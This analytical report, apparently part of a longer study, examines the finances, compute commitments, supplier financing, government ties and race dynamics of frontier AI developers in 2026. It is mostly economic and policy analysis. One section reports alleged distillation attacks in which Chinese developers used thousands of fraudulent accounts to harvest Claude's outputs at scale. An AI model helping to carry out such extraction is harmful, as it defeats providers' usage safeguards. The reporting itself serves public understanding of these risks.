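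Anthropic's loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026 was mostly an accounting effect. The company had issued notes that convert into shares. The notes rose in value with the shares, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for those six months at positive $3.9 billion and points out that it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

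OpenAI is losing much more. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives its latest quarterly operating loss as $13.5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% above an earlier forecast, and $40 billion next year. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last a little over three years at next year's projected rate. All these figures come from unnamed people, whereas Anthropic is legally responsible for what it files.

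OpenAI earned much less in the autumn than it had expected. Its third-quarter revenue was almost 50% higher than in the second quarter, GPT-6 was selling well, and the company forecast annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year. Some outlets reported $70 billion as the current figure, which *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected to $50 billion in October. Annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. 虎嗅网 reports that individuals and businesses both increased their spending by less than OpenAI had planned, and that GPT-6.2 won 5.9% of API spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in early December, but advertising brought in only about 6% of revenue.

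OpenAI may still be growing despite two flat months, which followed a quarter of nearly 50% growth. The company says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. But a developer that budgets for another 40% growth in a single quarter can't easily absorb an unpopular release.

### Why the revenue figures are hard to compare

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell some of their models through cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, but they record these sales differently. When a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and lists Amazon's fee as an expense. In early 2026, when a customer bought $100 of an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI counted only the $20 Microsoft passed on, according to The Decoder. US accounting rules allow both methods. An accounting professor told Axios for *Anthropic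 and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as that company, while OpenAI treated Microsoft as the seller on Azure.

Semafor reported in April that counting these sales as Anthropic does would have added as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annualised revenue. That estimate can't simply be added to today's figure, because Microsoft and OpenAI have since revised their deal, and Microsoft no longer passes on the 20%, according to The Information.

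Deducting the cloud companies' fees makes less difference to Anthropic's revenue, and would have lowered the 2025 figure by about 8%. That year, 47% of its revenue came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each of those dollars, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of a confidential draft that Reuters had obtained.

Annualised revenue also overstates the yearly income of any company that has grown during the year. OpenAI expects actual revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, half the annualised figure it had forecast for December, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026). Investors who tried to compare OpenAI and Anthropic on the same basis concluded that they didn't have enough information. Actual quarterly revenue is probably the least bad comparison, though the two companies still record cloud sales differently.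 虎嗅网 puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI.

### How much they have promised to pay

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for future compute, usually whether or not the buyer's revenue grows. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 2 listed $895.4 billion in compute and infrastructure commitments, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Eight days later, the company raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

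| | OpenAI (reported) | Anthropic (filed) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at a yearly rate | About $50 billion, annualised | About $68 billion, four times the third quarter |
| Cash and short-term investments | $130 billion | $131.9 billion, before going public |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Future commitments | About $750 billion | About $895 billion |
| Last payments | 2030 | 2045 |
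| Commitments divided by yearly revenue | 15 years | 13 years |

OpenAI has far less time to pay than Anthropic, although their results in the last row are similar. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, or 1.6 times its current revenue. If OpenAI really owes $750 billion by then, it must pay about $185 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. Using four times its estimated third-quarter revenue, or $40 billion, as its annual revenue raises OpenAI's commitments from 15 to almost 19 years of revenue.

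It is unclear how much of OpenAI's $750 billion is firmly committed, and Anthropic's filings show that the uncertain share can be large. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, regardless of how much it uses. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. But about $213.8 billion of the total either depends on conditions, such as whether a supplier can find financing or a building, or comes from contracts that one side can end. Anthropic may never owe that part, but it may also never receive the compute.

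Customers have promised Anthropic far less. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who sign fixed multi-year contracts. The company told investors that to pay for its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

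Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a developer has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much it will sell. If it orders too little, customers go elsewhere, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

### What a delay costs

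In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, the owner of its competitor xAI, $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's S-1. If Anthropic planned to run a new model on this compute but held the model back for three more months of safety tests, it would still owe SpaceX $3.75 billion for those months.

Anthropic would owe that amount even if it released the model on time, so the cost of the delay is what the compute would have earned with the new model, minus what it earns in the meantime. During those three months, Anthropic could use the chips to run its existing models, do research or carry out the safety tests themselves. In the third quarter, it earned about $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute. If the new model would earn that much and the existing ones $1.40, a figure chosen only for illustration, the delay would cost about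 $1.2 billion. If Anthropic had no other use for the chips, the delay would cost about $6.5 billion. Either way, Anthropic might also permanently lose some customers to a competitor that released first.

A delay therefore costs less when compute is scarce. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recounts that in June, SpaceX told the securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". By December, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips. If a surplus develops, a developer that holds back a model may have capacity that neither its own customers nor anyone else wants.

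A fixed contract makes waiting more expensive mainly because the developer can't stop paying. If Anthropic rented by the day, it could give up the chips during the delay and save the $3.75 billion. Under a fixed contract, it also needs enough cash to pay the bill while the new model earns nothing. A company with $130 billion can manage this, but the pressure to hurry is strongest on a developer with little cash, which might have to release the model to pay its bills even if it would earn more in the long run by waiting.

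The SpaceX contract has since grown. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, so three months would now cost $9.3 billion. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, which it can give from January 2027 on one of the two agreements and from March 2027 on the other. Anthropic's other large contracts are much harder to end. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year by Sean's calculation, and it can get out of them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract or, in Microsoft's case, fails to deliver some of the capacity.

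### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Supplier financing is investment or credit from a company that sells chips or cloud services to the firm it funds. People call it circular when the money returns to the supplier as purchases. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure. Both investors got shares. Microsoft also got a guaranteed sale and access to Claude for its customers, and Nvidia got more demand for its chips. Anthropic got compute sooner than it could have paid for it from sales. Its $30 billion commitment is twice the most the two companies agreed to invest, so at least half of the money has to come from customers or other investors.

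The table shows the main arrangements. The terms for Google and Amazon come from Zinner and Sean, and those for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI come from earnings-podcasts.pages.dev. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) gives the terms for Broadcom, a chip company. OpenAI and the chip designer AMD announced their terms in October 2025.

| Supplier | Financing | What the supplier gets | Its own competing product |
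|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $10 billion of Anthropic shares in 2026, up to $20 billion more | At least $121.3 billion of purchases, stake limited to 14.99% | Gemini |
| Amazon | About $5 billion of Anthropic shares in 2026, up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion of purchases, stake limited to 12% | Ergo |
| Microsoft | Early investor in OpenAI, up to $5 billion for Anthropic | About 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring; $250 billion of purchases from OpenAI and $44.9 billion from Anthropic | AI assistants for office work |
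| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion for Anthropic | Shares and demand for chips | Open-weight models |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of credit for Anthropic's chip rent | Rent and 9% interest | None |
| AMD | Rights for OpenAI to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | Chip orders of up to 6 gigawatts | None at the frontier |

OpenAI earns shares in AMD, up to about a tenth of the company, as it buys AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. A large order from OpenAI tends to raise that price, so if investors stay optimistic, the shares offset part of the cost of the chips. If they don't, OpenAI loses that discount.

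Some suppliers also back both of the leading independent developers. When OpenAI announced the first part of its funding round in February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. A supplier that finances several competitors has less stake in which one wins than in whether they all keep buying its products.

Anthropic has to keep growing to receive some of the money on offer. Google can defer part of its further $20 billion if Anthropic misses targets for revenue over the previous twelve months, though Zinner notes that Anthropic says it has always exceeded them. Amazon releases its $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. The revenue condition rewards speed more directly than any other term in these contracts, because a developer that held back a model long enough to miss a target could lose some of its funding just when its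 sales were weak.

Broadcom's credit lets Anthropic put off paying rent on chips. Broadcom charges 9% interest and adds it to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent put off for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. If Anthropic breaches the agreement, the rate on new notes rises to 13%.

### What leverage suppliers have

The suppliers have little formal say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". The suppliers' leverage comes from the compute they sell. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" in a shortage and learn enough about its operations to "inform their competitive strategies". Amazon and Google also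 collect money from many of Anthropic's customers on its behalf. At the end of 2025, they were responsible for collecting 60% of what customers owed it, according to 龙.

Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on them. It already spreads its work across four kinds of chip, and it has begun to lease chips in dedicated data centres that other firms will run for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. OpenAI had a similar problem with Microsoft. The law firm BCLP says OpenAI accepted a high degree of interdependence with a single partner that might become a key competitor. OpenAI has since won the right to sell its models through other clouds.

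Suppliers depend on the developers too. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon make up about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract. SpaceX received 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Elon Musk could take the computing capacity back for Grok next year, but SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue unless it found another buyer.

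### Does owning part of a rival soften competition?

Google's financial ties to Anthropic should weaken its incentive to compete with Claude, at least a little. Suppose a business moves $100 of spending from Gemini to Claude and buys Claude through Google's cloud. Google loses the Gemini sale but keeps a fee of about $16. Anthropic spends about $58 of each $100 of revenue on compute, some of it with Google. Google also owns a share of any profit, though Anthropic currently makes little or none. So Google gets back a good part of the sale, mostly as a supplier rather than as a shareholder, and has less reason to cut prices or rush out a model to win the customer back.

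In the racing model, this amounts to lower enmity. A 14.99% stake on its own would reduce the chance of disaster in the earlier example only from 80% to about 76%, but Google's income from selling compute could reduce enmity much further. These ties lower only Google's enmity, because Anthropic owns no part of Google and gains nothing when a customer chooses Gemini.

Google still appears to be trying to beat Anthropic. It has continued to release new flagship models and is gaining customers with the latest one. Supplier financing has probably increased competition so far, since Anthropic could not have paid for enough compute to reach the frontier without it. The effects on safety are mixed. A supplier's stake in a competitor may make the two companies less hostile, but its money also keeps an extra competitor in the race.

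### What antitrust authorities have done

Antitrust law, known in Europe as competition law, limits how far companies can reduce competition through agreements, mergers and other conduct. The US Federal Trade Commission began studying the partnerships in January 2024, when it ordered five companies to hand over information about them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report its staff published in January 2025, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

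The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted, exercise some control or be an exclusive supplier. Developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. Staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and engineers, make it difficult for a developer to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. Anthropic's later warnings to its investors closely match the last two concerns. But the report only described the partnerships and did not find that anyone had broken the law.

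In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority decided in each case that it could not review the same partnerships as mergers. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's British business was too small for Amazon's investment to qualify. Two months later it found that Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic for their partnership to qualify. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control of it. Since these were decisions about jurisdiction, the authority never ruled on whether the partnerships harmed competition.

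Among regulators, the US Department of Justice came closest to breaking up a partnership between a large technology company and an AI developer. In November 2024, after winning a case over Google's monopoly in internet search, it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it and help larger competitors. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only that Google give notice of future AI investments.

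All these decisions date from when the sums were far smaller. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $17 billion in one quarter of 2026, so a test based on its size could now have a different result. Limits on Google's and Amazon's stakes, and the use of non-voting shares, keep both companies well short of legal control. But these terms don't reduce Anthropic's dependence on a competitor's chips, which merger law is poorly suited to address.

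### Is the financing fragile?

The main worry is that a single event would hurt everyone at once. If customers stopped increasing their spending on AI, a supplier such as Google would lose compute sales, its shares in Anthropic would fall in value, and any credit it had given would become riskier. The Bank of England raised a similar concern in its December 2025 Financial Stability Report. It noted that AI companies were relying more on debt, described the valuations of AI-focused companies as stretched, and warned that a fall in share prices could also cause losses for lenders.

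Smaller suppliers are the most exposed, since many borrow against contracts with developers to buy the chips they rent out. Anthropic added a warning to its S-1 that capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if such suppliers lost their financing. One $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with them.

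Twice in two months, informal revenue figures from OpenAI, a private company, contributed to falls in other companies' shares. Technology shares dropped in October, partly because investors had recalculated OpenAI's revenue on Anthropic's basis and found the result disappointing. On December 4, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, Nvidia's shares fell by 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, by 12%. The report can't explain the whole fall, because Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a hostile Senate hearing the day before.

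The counterargument is that developers are buying compute to meet customer demand. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier. The $5 billion of short-term compute it bought in the third quarter cost much more than comparable compute under its long contracts, and a company with idle chips would have no reason to pay that premium. Demand may be less reliable than total revenue suggests, since Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who had violated its usage policy. Growth would still be strong after any plausible correction.

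Cape Fear Advisors projected Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters under two scenarios. Revenue would be about $194 billion if growth continues at the third-quarter rate, and about $82 billion if growth keeps slowing. Anthropic owes about $71 billion over roughly the same period, so even the lower figure would leave about $11 billion for salaries and everything else, and the company has ample cash if that isn't enough. Its finances therefore look safe for the next year or so. They are more doubtful from then until 2030, as the payments grow. The doubts are much greater for OpenAI, which reportedly has more to pay by 2030 and less revenue to pay it with.

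### Who would gain from a shortage of money?

Google would probably gain the most. It is within a few points of the leaders, designs its own chips, and could keep paying for training from its profits. Meta and Amazon have further to catch up but could also keep spending while others cut back. Anthropic would be in a stronger position than OpenAI because it loses much less money and has just raised a large sum. However, it might get less compute than it expected if its smaller suppliers failed.

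OpenAI could continue for some time on its reported $130 billion in cash. But its commitments average about $185 billion a year, and in such a year today's revenue would leave about $135 billion unpaid, slightly more than all its cash. It would have to renegotiate its contracts or choose between training new models and running ChatGPT for free users. Suppliers would have good reason to give it more time, because they would lose a huge customer if it failed, but they could ask for more shares or more control in return.

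The leading Chinese developers might get closer to the frontier, since they have shown they can follow it with far less compute. xAI's position depends on SpaceX, which could give Grok the chips it now rents to Anthropic but would then have to replace that income.

A funding shortage would not necessarily slow the race. Companies that could fund themselves would have less to fear from a delay, because some competitors would be cutting back. A developer that was running out of cash might see its next release as its last chance to attract investors, and take the kind of risk that a determined follower takes in Stafford and colleagues' model. It would also have less to lose from a lawsuit after an accident, because a company close to bankruptcy can't pay large damages.

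## How do governments back or restrict developers?

Governments provide some of the money in the race, and they can also take a developer's best model off the market at a day's notice. A government can own part of a developer, subsidise it, buy its products or restrict what it may buy and sell, so the label "state-backed" is vague. Most frontier developers deal with governments in several of these ways, and the same government often both helps and restricts a company.

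| Kind of involvement | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Government bodies own small parts of DeepSeek and Zhipu and a larger part of Moonshot | Gulf state funds own minority stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, xAI's parent |
| Subsidy | Vouchers for computing and cheap electricity from local governments | Tax breaks for data centres |
| Purchasing | Local governments use DeepSeek's models | The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic |
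| Restriction | US chip controls affect all of them; Beijing controls foreign investment and some exports | The Pentagon bars Anthropic; the Commerce Department briefly controlled access to its models |

### Who owns the Chinese developers

Ownership is the easiest of the four to measure. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traces each shareholder in five Chinese developers to its ultimate owners. The percentages mostly describe each developer's operating company inside China, because parent companies registered abroad don't publish their shareholders.

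DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund owned by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who still held 81.6% of DeepSeek in August 2026. It first took outside money in June, on unusual terms. Commercial investors got no votes and agreed not to sell for five years. The only outside investor with a vote was a national AI fund, which got a 0.28% stake. In October DeepSeek raised almost $16 billion more, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors, so the state's share has probably grown since WireScreen measured it.

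WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, although Moonshot appears to be private. The largest holder among them is the national pension fund, with 7.4%. All eighteen invested through other funds, so the figure doesn't show that the Chinese government chose to back Moonshot. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, state capital supplied 82% of new money for Chinese venture funds in 2024, so almost any successful Chinese start-up will have some of it. A clearer sign of state interest came in May 2026, when Yicai Global (2026) reported that the Beijing AI Industry Fund and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile had become Moonshot shareholders.

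Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University. Government bodies own 4.9% of it and the university owns 3.5%. The founder of MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, controls most of its votes, and Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%. Alibaba funds its own Qwen models from its retail and cloud income. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Its rival Tencent builds its own models and has also invested in all five developers that WireScreen examined, much as Google builds its own models and has invested in Anthropic.

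Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek is a state enterprise, but Moonshot has the most state ownership of these companies, and only DeepSeek gives a state fund a vote that other outside investors lack.

### Listings and impatient money

Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, months before any American frontier developer, and both sought more money from investors in July. Zhipu sought HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), according to *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026). MiniMax raised about half as much through new shares and convertible bonds, to spend on infrastructure and larger models. *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company's share price was falling at the time.

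Moonshot's valuation rose from $10 billion in January to $35 billion in July. It now plans to list in both Hong Kong and Shanghai, partly because it needs cash and partly because the queue to list in Hong Kong is long (Ruberry, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*). American investors are a less likely source of that cash. In late April, China's economic planning agency told Moonshot and two other developers to get clearance before accepting US capital, according to Fortune (2026).

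State funding can push a company to move quickly, even when the funding is officially long-term. China's government investment funds nominally last 15 to 20 years, but Wang explains that they pass money down through regional funds and private firms that want results much sooner. Local officials change posts every three to five years. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which makes the company buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a deadline for going public. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. A developer under such a clause has a strong reason to release something impressive before the deadline. DeepSeek is under much less pressure from its investors, who can't sell for five years.

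### What the chip controls do

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these. Commerce extended the controls to the slower chips in October 2023. President Trump relaxed the controls in December 2025, agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue, and Commerce began considering licences case by case.

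The chip controls do seem to hurt Chinese developers. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. By 2026 it needed money as well as chips. *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the October round was mainly to pay for computing power, and that DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. A researcher told China Daily that state investors increasingly offer access to compute as well as cash, and pointed to DeepSeek's reported move to Huawei chips. Wang says many Chinese data centres stand idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity. China evidently has enough data centre buildings but too few suitable chips where they are needed.

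Smuggling and chips rented abroad also affect how well the export controls work. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on restricted Nvidia chips, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). If the accusation is true, K3 is good evidence that Chinese developers can get around the controls, but not that they can reach the frontier without American chips.

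### Why they give their models away

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese developers turned to open-weight models soon after two shocks in late 2022, the chip controls and the release of ChatGPT. Publishing weights lets companies that are behind build on one another's work. A developer short of chips also loses fewer sales by letting others run its model, because it couldn't serve all those customers anyway. A foreign business that wouldn't send its data to a Chinese company may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers.

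Domestic competition also pushes Chinese developers to release open-weight models. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, and the resulting price war cut the cost of using them by more than 90%. With so little to earn per customer, developers looked abroad. By Wang's figures, Chinese open-weight models made up about 41% of downloads in March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Alibaba, however, has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed.

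Beijing may soon have more control over AI exports. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some kinds of model, agent and computing cluster. A developer would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public and offers a simpler licence for new open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register such exports in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, but getting a licence takes time, and the government could refuse one for a model it considers too valuable or dangerous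 to publish.

### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers do it routinely with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done so. DeepSeek replied that September, in material published with its *Nature* paper, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

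In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on internet addresses, payment and request data, and patterns of use. It said that some of the Moonshot traffic matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions.

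Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check who controlled the accounts. The company has a commercial interest in the accusation and a political one, because it has long argued for tighter chip controls. But the accusation is specific, and making false claims about named competitors would be risky.

Even if Anthropic is right about who copied its models, how much they gained is uncertain. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to teach smaller models to reason, and they improved greatly. Anthropic's figures for Moonshot and MiniMax are well above 800,000, while its figure for DeepSeek is less than a fifth of that. Copying on this scale could save months of work on particular skills, but it can't replace the original training on trillions of words or explain DeepSeek's published improvements in efficiency. Developers that copy this way still depend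 partly on more advanced competitors for their progress.

### What the Gulf states bought

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have large state funds, cheap energy and few AI companies of their own near the frontier. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, invested in OpenAI in 2024 and was a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project. MGX also helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX.

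The companies rarely disclose how much each fund paid, but some of what the Gulf governments wanted is public. OpenAI and its partners are building a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and xAI agreed to a 500-megawatt one in Saudi Arabia. These projects need American chips, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Emirates had promised to match its investment at home with investment in American data centres. In effect, the Gulf states offered money and electricity in exchange for compute on their own soil, which also required Washington's permission.

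Anthropic appears to have given its Gulf investors only shares. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed building data centres in the region on security grounds. In a memo to staff that *Wired* obtained in July 2025, he conceded that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. Anthropic had warned against this money but accepted it to keep up, which is fairly direct evidence that competition can change what a developer is willing to do.

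### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government is an important customer of the leading AI developers, though it owns no part of them. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar ones. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding.

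In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government may legally buy. The Pentagon argued that the law already set limits and that a supplier shouldn't add its own to military decisions.

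On February 27, after a deadline passed, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". The designation stops military contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Congress wrote the relevant laws mainly to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

Anthropic sued in March. It needed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and challenges to one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The courts reached opposite results:

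- In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She ruled that Anthropic was no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had retaliated against it for its views, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.
- On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes.

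The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

OpenAI gained most directly. Within hours of Trump's order, it announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said its contract also excluded mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, although it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. xAI had already agreed to lawful-use terms. People worry about this mechanism in a race, where one developer insists on restrictions and the customer finds competitors who will accept weaker ones.

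However, the cost of refusing was modest. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, $200 million is little more than one day's revenue. Anthropic told the court in March that the wider damage could reach billions of dollars in 2026, and it warned in its S-1 that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contract protections. But its revenue kept rising quickly, and some of the publicity helped, with Claude becoming the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day after Trump's order. A smaller company that relied on government work might not have survived refusing.

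### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A second conflict affected far more customers. On June 12, 2026, the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by switching the models off for everyone (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*).

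A senior Trump administration official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5 had triggered export controls on its latest models (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By June 27, the government had begun letting selected companies use the models again, and OpenAI had agreed to let the government screen users of OpenAI's new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

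Zhipu was one beneficiary of Fable 5's shutdown. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) describes the gap left by Fable 5 as part of a rare opportunity for Zhipu to raise money. But Zhipu's shares had by then risen about 2,000%, and a shutdown less than two weeks old can explain only a little of that. Foreign customers did learn that Washington could cut off an American model without notice, which nobody can do to an open-weight model that customers have already downloaded.

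The episode gave other developers another reason to be careful, because a competitor had lost its best product for almost three weeks after handling a security problem poorly. How well that incentive works depends on the government's judgement. If developers think politics decided the matter, they will put more effort into lobbying than into testing.

### Must the United States keep going because of China?

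The US government describes AI as a race with China. It titled its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*, and two months earlier Vice President JD Vance suggested that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if they paused and China didn't. A more careful version of the argument is that the most capable AI may bring large military and economic advantages, and that a short lead could become permanent if AI takes over AI research. Neither country can easily check whether the other has stopped training. On this view, a unilateral slowdown would leave the danger in place and hand control of the technology to an authoritarian government and to developers who may be less careful.

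The small gap between the United States and China supports this. If American developers stopped for six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, China would go from about three months behind to about three months ahead.

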